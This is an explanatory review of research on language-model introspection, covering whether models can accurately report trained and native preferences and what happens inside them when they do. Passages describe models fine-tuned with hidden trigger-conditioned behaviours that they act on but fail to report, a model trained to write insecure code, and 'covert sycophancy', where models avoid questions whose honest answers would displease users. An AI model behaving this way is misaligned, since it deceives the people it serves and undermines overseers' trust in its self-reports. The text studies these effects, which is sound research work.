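This suggests that GPT-5.2 can partly predict where its reasoning will lead, which would be useful in self-reports about preferences. But the comparison involves no other model, so it doesn't show privileged access. The request for a prediction may also just improve the model's analysis of the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues found that the request made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this makes the analysis more careful. If so, the model may reach a better answer without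 using any knowledge about itself.

In a small further experiment, Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its answer would be one of 50 randomly generated labels. They then asked it to predict that word, a task not included in the fine-tuning. The model's predictions came to match its new labels. Similarity to other models can't explain this, because there is no reason to expect another model to use those labels. But the model may only have learned to produce the label whenever it sees the familiar question, even within a request for a prediction.

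### An outsider with the same budget

Results like these depend heavily on which outsider the model is compared with. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that covers every possible outsider. Under this definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

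Song and colleagues offer their definition as a replacement for a looser one by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who count an accurate report as introspective if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could read the thermometer just as well.

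Comşa and Shanahan gave the example of a model that wrote a short sentence and judged from it whether its temperature setting was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google, at 21 settings between 0 and 2. The models' reports varied with the style of sentence the prompt asked for. None of the models did better than chance, and the model that wrote a sentence judged its temperature no better than the other models did. This is not introspection under the definition that requires a model to judge itself better than a third party could with the same computation, because a third party can read the sentence and judge equally well.

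Self-prediction also has difficulty meeting the definition. To find out which country Llama would add to a list, an outsider can give Llama the list and read the answer. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict a letter of that answer, and it is more reliable. If a third party may use the model in this way, most of the predictions in the 2024 experiment don't meet the definition. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite that experiment as evidence of privileged self-access in larger, fine-tuned models, so they may have in mind a third party who can't use the model this way.

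Reports about general preferences are more likely to pass. To learn how heavily a model weighs suction when it chooses a vacuum system, an outsider has to collect many choices and fit a regression. The model can give a number in a single reply. If that number is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from one or two choices, the model meets the definition. It does not have to beat an outsider who collects thousands of choices, though Singh and colleagues point out that such an outsider could recover the weights. This seems a sensible standard for self-reports, since people ask for them largely to avoid running the experiment.

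The standard can also show when asking the model is pointless. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and had them predict how they would behave in other situations. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what the models did, while those of a different model that read the same record reached 0.28.

### Using an internal state and representing it

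Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access, by which they mean that a report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. They show that an experiment can easily fail to establish this. Li Ji-An and others had earlier sorted sentences into two groups by the internal activity each one produced in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to, apparently by monitoring its own activity. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the initial encoding of the words, before the model had processed them in context, and it did as well as Llama or better. Llama may therefore have sorted the sentences by their content instead.

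Their second condition is second-order computation, in which a model represents one of its internal states as its own, with a content like "my answer was a guess", and uses that representation. This condition is needed because everything a model writes depends on its internal states, so dependence alone can't make a report introspective. A model that labels a film review as favourable uses an internal encoding of the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to programs that can use the values in their memory and also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

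Accurate self-reports don't show that a model represents its own states. Suppose tampering with a model makes some internal quantity unusually large, and a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever that quantity passes a threshold. The reports would be reliable and would depend on the model's internal state, but the rule responds to a large number and need not represent anything about the model.

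Self-simulation can meet the first condition without the second for the same reason. An outsider can't recover Llama's "Togo" from the prompt, but extracting the "o" works the same way whether the word is Llama's own answer or part of someone else's question. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument, close to the similarity objection, about studies in which models learn to describe their own internal activity better than other models can. In their view, another model would first have to learn to translate that activity into its own internal representations, so the advantage follows from how the models are built.

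In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes a position between the two sides. He attributes models' advantage to the abstractions they have learned, but does not take it as evidence that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. He would call this ability self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation, and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. His example is a model that can tell whether it knows about a particular person. It does this through a mechanism that appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about the person, so it can correctly report the limits of its knowledge without inspecting that knowledge.

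This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. It allows for a real self-prediction advantage and explains why similar models should share much of it, since they will have learned similar abstractions.

Lindsey tested for awareness of internal states more directly. He added a pattern associated with a word to the activity inside Claude and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the word about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues also tested prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some topic, without altering its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these cases too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as an answer, the models could not reliably tell this apart from an injection, so they may only have noticed that something was unusual.

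Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reach a more favourable conclusion, although both helped write the equal-cost definition. They hold that large open models introspect in this experiment, but detect only that something has happened and cannot reliably identify what. In 30 trials without an injected thought, Qwen3-235B never reported one. It detected an injection but named the wrong word 4,733 times, and about 75% of those wrong guesses were "apple". A self-report about preferences with this weakness would be of little use, because people want to know which things the model prefers.

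The second condition hardly matters in itself to someone who only wants accurate reports about preferences. Self-simulation would serve them well enough, whether or not the model represents the simulated choice as its own. Singh and colleagues mention the strip of metal that bends as the temperature changes. A thermostat that relies on the strip works even if the strip doesn't represent the temperature in any rich sense.

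The condition does help predict when reports will stay accurate. Singh and colleagues suggest that a real representation of the model's own processing should work across many kinds of case, and that the model should also use it for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. A report based on a narrow shortcut is accurate only while the shortcut's cue matches the fact being reported. For example, a model that says it favours long-term benefit because assistants usually say so would be right until fine-tuning changed what it chose. The distinction matters most for an agent that revises its own preferences, because it has to identify a preference as something it could keep or change.

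Whatever the mechanism, a self-report grounded in a preference should change when the preference changes. Researchers can check this by giving a model a preference that neither it nor any related model had before, then asking the model about that preference.

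## Reporting preferences instilled by training

When researchers train a preference into a model, they know in advance what an accurate self-report would be. If the preference is arbitrary, the model can't guess it from what assistants usually like. In two experiments from 2025, researchers asked models to describe preferences learned only from examples of choices.

### A trained taste for risk

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked about their attitude to risk. The training examples did not label either option as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports one exchange in which a model, asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking".

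Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. They trained it on choices such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. They then asked whether it preferred risk or safety, how it thought it had been trained to choose between lotteries, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All of its answers matched its training. A larger model they had trained to write insecure code correctly reported this in 82% to 85% of its answers.

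The scores for risk are high partly because the test is easy. The model has only two directions to choose from, and training that makes it favour risk might also make it more likely to write the word "risk" whenever that is an answer option.

Models are worse at reporting preferences that depend on circumstances. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to avoid them otherwise. It chose correctly in nearly all new cases, but it did worse than before the training on questions about whether it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had better results on this task, so the failure may be specific to the model or the training method. The result still shows that a model can learn a preference thoroughly without being able to report it.

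### Five weights for a flat

Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detailed reports in *Self-Interpretability*. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences made up of five numbers, which the models were unlikely to guess correctly. The models chose on behalf of 100 characters, each making a different kind of purchase, such as a flat, a refrigerator or a holiday.

Suppose Macbeth is choosing a flat. The researchers draw a random target weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features. A computer then generates pairs of flats and calculates which one Macbeth should prefer. The numbers in this example are invented. Each difference is flat A's value minus flat B's, divided by the feature's range.

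| Feature | Flat A | Flat B | Difference | Target weight | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1,200 sq ft | 800 sq ft | 0.40 | −40 | 5 | 70 |
| Daylight | 4 hours | 8 hours | −0.50 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Ceiling height | 9 ft | 10 ft | −0.25 | 50 | 30 | −40 |
| Noise | 40 dB | 60 dB | −0.50 | 20 | −30 | −30 |
| Age of building | 10 years | 30 years | −0.40 | −70 | −80 | −30 |

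Multiplying each difference by its target weight and adding the results gives

0.40 × (−40) − 0.50 × 80 − 0.25 × 50 − 0.50 × 20 − 0.40 × (−70) = −50.5.

The total is negative, so the correct answer is flat B. The training example shows the model the two flats and the answer "B", but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,000 choices generated this way.

They then fitted weights to the model's choices between new pairs of flats to find what it had actually learned, which may differ from the target. This Macbeth should slightly prefer small, noisy flats, but the model has drifted back towards what most buyers want. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that common sense affected their models in this way.

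The model reports its weights in a separate context window, where it again sees two flats but doesn't say which it would choose. In the example, the fitted weights correlate at 0.84 with the target weights and at 0.52 with the reported weights.

The actual results were close to those in the example. Across all 500 weights, the correlation between target and fitted weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well. Faithfulness, the correlation between fitted and reported weights, was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports were therefore informative but imprecise, accounting for 25% to 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. As the example shows, a report with this level of faithfulness can correctly rank daylight near the top and still give ceiling height the wrong sign.

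Common-sense guessing can't explain the result. Someone guessing would assume that buyers want more space, but a random weight on floor area is as likely to be negative as positive. The trained models had drifted somewhat towards common sense, so a sensible guess might still have matched their fitted weights a little. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models, without the training, to report the weights. The original models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' fitted weights.

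The models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices either, because each report began with an empty context. Simulating a choice between the two flats in the question would not help much, since many different sets of weights would lead to the same choice.

Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims about introspection, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. The experiment shows that a model can describe a preference it has learned only from examples. It does not establish a self-prediction advantage, because the comparison models had seen none of the training choices.

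### Training in self-report

Plunkett and colleagues next tried to make the reports more accurate. They fine-tuned the models again, this time on examples of correct reports for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. For instance, a model might learn to report Macbeth's weights for flats correctly and then have to report another character's weights for holidays.

The researchers also tested preferences they had not instilled. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, including choices between breakfast cereals for Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*. The researchers fitted weights to these choices and compared the weights with the models' reports before and after training in self-report.

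| Correlation between fitted and reported weights | Before training in self-report | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, preferences not instilled | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, preferences not instilled | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The gains are large. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found in people on similar tasks at about 0.80. The improvement on new characters, which suggests that the models learned something more general than reciting the weights from their training, matters most because people mainly want to know about preferences that nobody deliberately put into a model.

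It is less clear that the models learned self-knowledge. The request for weights is somewhat ambiguous, because a model that avoids noisy flats could write 80 to mean that noise matters a lot, or −80 to mean that noise counts against a flat. The model would learn from correct examples to write −80, which would raise the correlation even if it knew no more about its choices than before. This could account for part of the gain on both kinds of preference.

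Common sense could again explain accurate reports when the weights are no longer random. If a model chooses cereals sensibly and also reports sensible weights, the two will agree even if the report has no other connection to the choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suspect that this is why most of the Qwen3 models they tested gave reports that were more faithful than chance before any training. It probably also explains much of the 0.40 to 0.46 that Plunkett and colleagues found at the start. It is a weaker explanation of the later rise, because the models were trained on correct reports of random weights, which did not reward them for reporting sensible ones.

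### Whose preferences these are

Plunkett and colleagues call the weights they did not instil "native". In this experiment, those weights reflect the model's beliefs about what a character would like, although the word suggests the model's own preferences. A model that picks the cheaper cereal for Jean Valjean may do so because its training data describes him as poor. It could make the opposite choice for a rich character, and neither choice would show what it picks as an ordinary assistant.

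These choices still count as preferences if they are described as what the model is disposed to choose when it plays Jean Valjean. But reporting them correctly may require only knowledge of Jean Valjean. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes this point with Spider-Man. A model might write Spider-Man's answer to a reporter who asks which virtues matter most, and separately write his reply to a villain who proposes that they rule the town together. The two answers will probably agree because the model draws on the same knowledge of Spider-Man for both, which doesn't require it to examine its own thoughts.

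The instilled weights avoid this problem to some extent, since a model can't learn Macbeth's preferences about ceiling height from the play. Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly to keep the 100 sets of preferences distinct, and partly because developers often train assistants to deny having preferences. They report similar results from later experiments that used no characters and instead told the model how to make its own choices.

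When a model speaks as an assistant, it may rely on a description of the assistant, just as it would rely on a description of Spider-Man when playing him. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that training on risky choices could add something like "the assistant likes risks" to this description. The model would then use the description both to make choices and to describe itself. Its self-report would be useful to someone deciding which tasks to give the assistant, even if the model did not produce it by introspection.

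### Whether the report retrieves a stored fact

A report can match an instilled preference without depending on the process that makes the choices. For example, training a model on Macbeth's choices between flats might change how it compares flats and, separately, store the fact that Macbeth cares most about daylight. When someone asks how much weight each feature gets, the model could retrieve the stored fact without using the process that compares flats. The report would be accurate, because both effects come from the same examples, but it would not be grounded in that process.

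Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* and argue that it affects both 2025 experiments. Betley and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own results, since they could not tell whether the models' reports depended on the models' tendencies or whether training had produced the two independently. Morris and Plunkett compare the problem to that of a person who has read that people judge events to be likely when examples come easily to mind. The person may correctly report using this shortcut without having noticed themselves using it.

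The obvious remedy is to change how a model chooses without giving it any information about the change, and see whether its report changes too. This is hard to do with preferences, because any method of instilling a liking for daylight has to involve daylight. An example in which Macbeth takes the brighter flat trains the model to choose bright flats, but it also gives the model information about Macbeth that it could store. Morris and Plunkett know of only one experiment that avoids this problem, Lindsey's test of whether Claude notices an injected thought. An injected pattern for words in capital letters contains no information about injections, so it is unlikely to teach the model to report one.

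The researchers did not train the models on any choices for Jean Valjean, so fine-tuning could not have stored his weights as a fact. Better reports about him are therefore some evidence that the models drew on whatever they used to choose. But a model could also have inferred plausible weights from what it read about him in pretraining.

There is evidence that a model's choices and self-reports can have a common source for simple preferences, such as a taste for risk. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that fine-tuning for risky or safe choices did little more than add one constant pattern to the model's internal activity. Training only such a pattern, with the rest of the model unchanged, also led the model to describe its attitude to risk correctly. The words most closely associated with the pattern for safety included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They propose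 that the training activates a representation of caution that the model already uses for many purposes.

If they are right, the model does not need to store a separate fact about its attitude to risk. The same representation influences the choice and the report, so weakening it should change both. The report would then be grounded, but this would not show that the model represents its own attitude as such, which Singh and colleagues also require for introspection. Their explanation also does not explain how a model reports five separate weights for each of 100 characters, since a single constant pattern could not hold them all.

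Other evidence suggests that choices and reports about risk often have different sources. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added patterns to the internal activity of four small open models. The models played two games in which they turned over cards or pumped up a balloon, risking their winnings with each further step. They also answered questionnaires about their personality and willingness to take risks. Patterns derived from descriptions of a risk-taking person clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the choices in none of 40. Patterns derived from the models' own choices in the games had a large effect on those choices but little effect on the questionnaire answers.

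The second result is not necessarily a failure of self-knowledge. A pattern derived from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may have encoded a habit of turning over more cards rather than a general taste for risk. An accurate self-report of that habit would not describe the model as a thrill-seeker. The first result is more worrying for people who rely on self-reports, because a model can start to describe itself as a risk-taker while choosing much as before.

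A stored fact can also fall out of date. If someone altered only the process that compares flats, the model would keep reporting its old preference for daylight. Further training might also correct the stored fact, but not necessarily at the same time. Atkinson and colleagues found that a large Qwen3 model learned to choose by its new weights well before it could report them. An agent that trained a new preference into itself could also act on it for some time while still misreporting it.

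## What changes inside a model when its reports become accurate

A model's accurate report about its preferences could come from the process that makes its choices or from a separately stored fact, and its answers alone can't show which. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson and colleagues therefore compared the internal workings of models that reported their preferences accurately with those of models that did not.

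They trained Qwen3 models to choose for fictional characters according to random weights, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. Prometheus, for example, chooses between hotels that differ in distance from the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. Faithfulness is again the correlation between fitted and reported weights.

A high score for faithfulness doesn't show that a report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it shares a cause inside the model with the behaviour it describes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, define grounding slightly differently, calling a report grounded if changing the internal state would change the report. Grounding matters in practice under either definition. Morris and Plunkett argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that grounded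 reports are more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, because training can't teach a model a fact about every possible situation.

### Choosing well before reporting well

The researchers left the models' own parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the output of the existing ones. The training examples contained only choices, with no requests for the model to describe its weights.

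Atkinson and colleagues did this with five models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest came to report its new preferences accurately. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had negative faithfulness, so the features they reported favouring tended to be ones that counted against a hotel in their choices. Their reports contained some information about their preferences, but with the sign reversed, whereas reports made in ignorance would give a correlation near zero. The researchers have no firm explanation for the reversal.

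The largest model learned to choose long before it learned to report. Each training step used 32 choices, spread over 100 characters.

| Training step | Choices per character so far | Correlation of target and fitted weights | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 320 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | about 960 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model's reports accounted for about 6% of the variation in its fitted weights. By step 3,000, they accounted for about 69%, although the model's training between those steps consisted only of making choices.

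Faithfulness had also fallen sharply early in training before it recovered. This would make sense if the model kept describing the sensible preferences it started with while its choices were already changing to fit the random ones.

Atkinson and colleagues picked the settings for the main run from 15 trials, which they scored partly on faithfulness, so the result shows what a model of this size can do but not what it usually does. They also repeated the experiment with two of Google's Gemma-4 models. Again, only the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, combined good choices with accurate reports, and only under some settings. The reports either improved together with the choices, with no delay, or stayed poor. The delay may therefore be specific to Qwen3, but models in both families can choose well and report badly.

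Bozoukov and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that could report its own taste for risk, even when they put the smallest possible adapter on just one layer. A model therefore doesn't need 32 billion parameters to report something this simple.

Training a model to report can also remove the delay. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, gave Qwen3-14B hidden behaviours, such as replying in French whenever a rare string appeared in the prompt. They then trained a second adapter to keep the internal pattern associated with the new behaviour active while the model answered general questions about itself. With this adapter, accurate reports appeared as soon as the model had learned the behaviour, so the information was available inside the model early on. But the researchers had used the model's own training examples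 to find the pattern, so the result does not show that the model could have found it without help.

### Where the preference sits

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B has 64. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer changes in turn. At the first layer, the list represents little more than the token itself. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers run in a fixed order, a late layer can influence an earlier one only through the tokens that the model writes.

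Atkinson and colleagues located the new preferences by removing the adapter from all layers above or below a certain point and checking whether the model still chose by its trained weights. If it chose just as well without the adapter in the top 20 layers, for instance, the preferences must be in lower layers. The researchers found that the preferences moved to earlier layers as training continued. They suggest that the model already had ways of putting information into words, and that these could use a preference only if it was in an early enough layer.

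The preferences and the reports both changed during the same training, so this experiment alone can't show that the move improved the reports. The researchers therefore controlled where a model could store its preferences, by training the adapter on only the first layers of Qwen3-14B and leaving the rest unchanged. The model's reports were more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

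The smaller number of parameters in an adapter on fewer layers doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When the researchers froze the early layers and trained only the later ones, faithfulness was about zero or negative in every case. This is the best evidence that the adapter's location matters. The improvement also shows that the 14-billion-parameter model was capable of more accurate reports. Training every layer apparently put at least some of its preferences where its reports couldn't draw on them.

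Models have a similar problem with some factual questions. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A model usually identifies John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may lack what they need to find his wife. Biran and colleagues could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers by copying the internal activity from a later layer into an earlier one. That figure depends on picking the best pair of layers for each question, but the result shows that a model can have information too late to use it.

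The order of the layers may also explain why the delay was much less clear when Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before reporting. Atkinson and colleagues had trained the model without written reasoning, but when they allowed it during testing, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout, with no early collapse. Written reasoning lets information from late layers reach the early ones. The model might also have worked through some choices in writing and inferred its weights from them, as an outsider could. The researchers tested the effect of written reasoning on only one training run.

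### Whether choosing and reporting use the same parts

If a report is grounded, the parts of the model that matter for choosing should also matter for reporting. Researchers can find these parts with activation patching, in which they copy one part's activity from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. They have to run the model again for every part they test. Atkinson and colleagues used attribution patching, a much faster approximation that Nanda describes in *Attribution Patching*. It estimates every part's effect at once from how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part.

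They took two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one from step 1,000, when its reports were poor, and a later one whose reports were accurate. On top of each they trained very small adapters, each on the choices of a single character. This gave 32 pairs of adapters, with the same character in both halves of a pair. For each adapter they calculated how much every part contributed to choosing, which gives a list of numbers **a**, and how much it contributed to reporting, which gives a list **b**. Attribution similarity is the cosine similarity of the two lists,

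(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …)).

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if no part contributes to both choosing and reporting. As an invented example, suppose an adapter has three parts that contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choosing. If they contribute 2, 2 and 0 to reporting, the similarity is 0.89. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.10.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, layer 38 contributed most to both choosing and reporting. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 still contributed most to reporting, but layer 49 contributed most to choosing. The unfaithful models seem to have based their reports on an earlier stage of processing than the one where the preference had most of its effect.

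Attribution patching is an approximation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that it can miss parts that matter. The gap between faithful and unfaithful models was also much smaller when Atkinson and colleagues used a cruder version of the calculation. They therefore tested the result directly by switching on only the parts of an adapter that contributed most to reporting and measuring how much of its effect on choices came back. They then did the reverse. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect, so the approximation probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

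The researchers selected the 32 pairs by three criteria, but the gap was still 0.21 among 10 pairs they drew without using those criteria. The test is much weaker for judging a single report. Scores varied so widely among the faithful models that some overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Within the model from step 1,000, similarity tended to be higher for characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its uncertainty range nearly reached zero.

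A faithful model with low similarity could be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, which gives an accurate report without any grounding, or it could be a grounded model that the test missed. High similarity is better evidence of grounding, but it isn't conclusive, because one part of a network can serve several functions. An adapter could hold a rule for choosing and a separate description of that rule in the same place.

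Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar link in a model they had trained to explain itself. Qwen3-8B had to report whether its answer to an exam question would change if the researchers removed a hint. When they altered its internal activity at various points, the effects on its answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model whose explanations tracked its current behaviour less well.

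Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, and its behaviour changed somewhat during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A model whose preferences changed gradually might therefore keep its self-reports up to date more easily than one whose preferences changed all at once, though nobody has tested this with preferences.

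### Preferences that a model acts on but can't report

At step 1,000, Qwen3-32B's preferences reliably determined its choices, but it could barely describe them when asked directly. A poor self-report is therefore weak evidence that a model has no stable preference.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of separation between using information and reporting it. The researchers identified a small part of Claude's internal activity that it can put into words, mostly in layers between 38% and 92% of the way through the model. They gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this part. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so the information that guided its writing did not depend on the part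 that guided its report.

This makes it doubtful that depth alone explains the failures of Qwen3-32B. Layers 38 and 49 are about 59% and 77% of the way through its 64 layers, so both would fall within the reportable range if Qwen3 resembles Claude. The preference may have been at a suitable depth but in a form the model could use only for choosing.

A model can also fail to report information because something else suppresses the report. Zou and colleagues altered three models' internal activity at one of ten positions in a text, then asked the models which position had changed, if any. One small group of components affected whether a model reported any change, and another helped select the position. When the researchers returned the first group to its normal state, the models often answered that nothing had changed, even though the second group still carried information about the position.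 If preferences work the same way, moving them to earlier layers would not always be enough to make a model report them.

The preferences that Atkinson and colleagues trained into their models were also much simpler than most preferences people would want a model to report. Each consists of five numbers that the model multiplies and adds, so it can't represent a guest who minds noise only when the room is above a bar. The models also made choices for fictional characters. The researchers trained small adapters instead of the whole network, which has far more room to store a preference separately from its description. They hope the method will eventually help to judge reports that nobody can check from outside, but so far they have been able to validate it only on preferences they trained in themselves.

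## Preferences models state and tasks they pick

Researchers must first measure a finished assistant's choices before they can check its reports about the preferences it already has. Those choices may be too inconsistent for any report to describe well.

### Whether there is a preference to report

Wang and colleagues made the broadest measurement of this kind in August 2026, when they had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, both options were the same task in different amounts, such as sorting 20 words into alphabetical order or sorting 40. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, like writing metaphors or crossword clues. After the researchers adjusted for answer length, the models generally chose the smaller amount more often when the task was tedious, which a simple tendency to keep answers short would not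 explain. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that don't, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but the researchers also made up 20 "leisure" questions. To do this, they first let models write about anything they liked, and the models mostly wrote contemplative essays, often about memory or attention. The researchers then worked out questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other kind. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgements.

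The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome to the person asking. These questions scored 310 points lower on the chess-rating scale than otherwise similar ones, which means a model would pick one over a similar question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. Asking models about it would be revealing, because assistants usually describe themselves as honest and helpful and don't mention this tendency. But the researchers did not ask for self-reports, so their experiment can't show whether the models know they do this.

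More capable models also made more coherent choices. Wang and colleagues estimated how often a model's choices among three random questions would form a cycle, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this trend comes from weaker models favouring whichever option appears first, which can itself produce cycles. Without the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions. For occupational tasks it was −0.25, which is compatible with no trend.

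Wang and colleagues count cycles caused by position as incoherence, just as they do other cycles. The cause matters for self-reports, though, because a model that nearly always takes the first option could truthfully report that it has no preference between the tasks. After removing the effect of position, the researchers found that preferences were stronger in more capable models, for both questions and occupational tasks. More capable models therefore seem to have preferences definite enough to report.

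A single ranking may still be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that cyclic preferences come from several rankings, each of which is coherent. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Overall, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections, where voters with consistent opinions can produce a cyclic result.

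Researchers usually assume that a model has one ranking and makes random errors. If the errors are independent, and A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In the example, A should beat C at least two times in three but does so only one time in three. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. In nearly every case, violations of this rule were larger than a single ranking could explain, and they remained when the wording and order of the options were kept the same.

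They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. It sets the probability of picking *i* over *j* at

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · exp(uᵢₖ) / (exp(uᵢₖ) + exp(uⱼₖ))],

where πₖ is how often the model uses ranking *k*, uᵢₖ is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance that it picks at random instead. In most cases, this predicted choices between new pairs as well as or better than a single ranking did. On dilemmas about whom a driverless car should sacrifice, DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, while Google's Gemma 4 31B used one. But Gemma used about three when it had to judge which of two jokes was funnier.

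Models also showed extra rankings when they compared facts, so these rankings do not always reflect competing values. When DeepSeek-R1 compared the populations of 50 American cities, it placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also have no independent evidence that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models. If they are right about choices that involve values, however, a model that says it prefers A could be correct in one conversation and wrong in the next. An accurate self-report would have to include how often the model follows each ranking.

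The answer format can also affect how models rate tasks. In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks differently depending on whether they replied freely or in a fixed format.

### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, describes two tests of which tasks the model prefers. Anthropic ran one, and Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, ran the other as part of an assessment of the model's possible welfare.

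Anthropic assembled 3,600 tasks, most of them modelled on ordinary user requests, and repeatedly asked Claude to choose between two and complete the one it preferred. Claude favoured difficult tasks more strongly than any earlier model in the comparison did, and the difficult tasks were usually also complex. Its explanations fit this pattern. For example, it chose designing an art experience about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, explaining that the filter was more useful but the art was more captivating. On this evidence, Claude's description of its own tastes was broadly correct.

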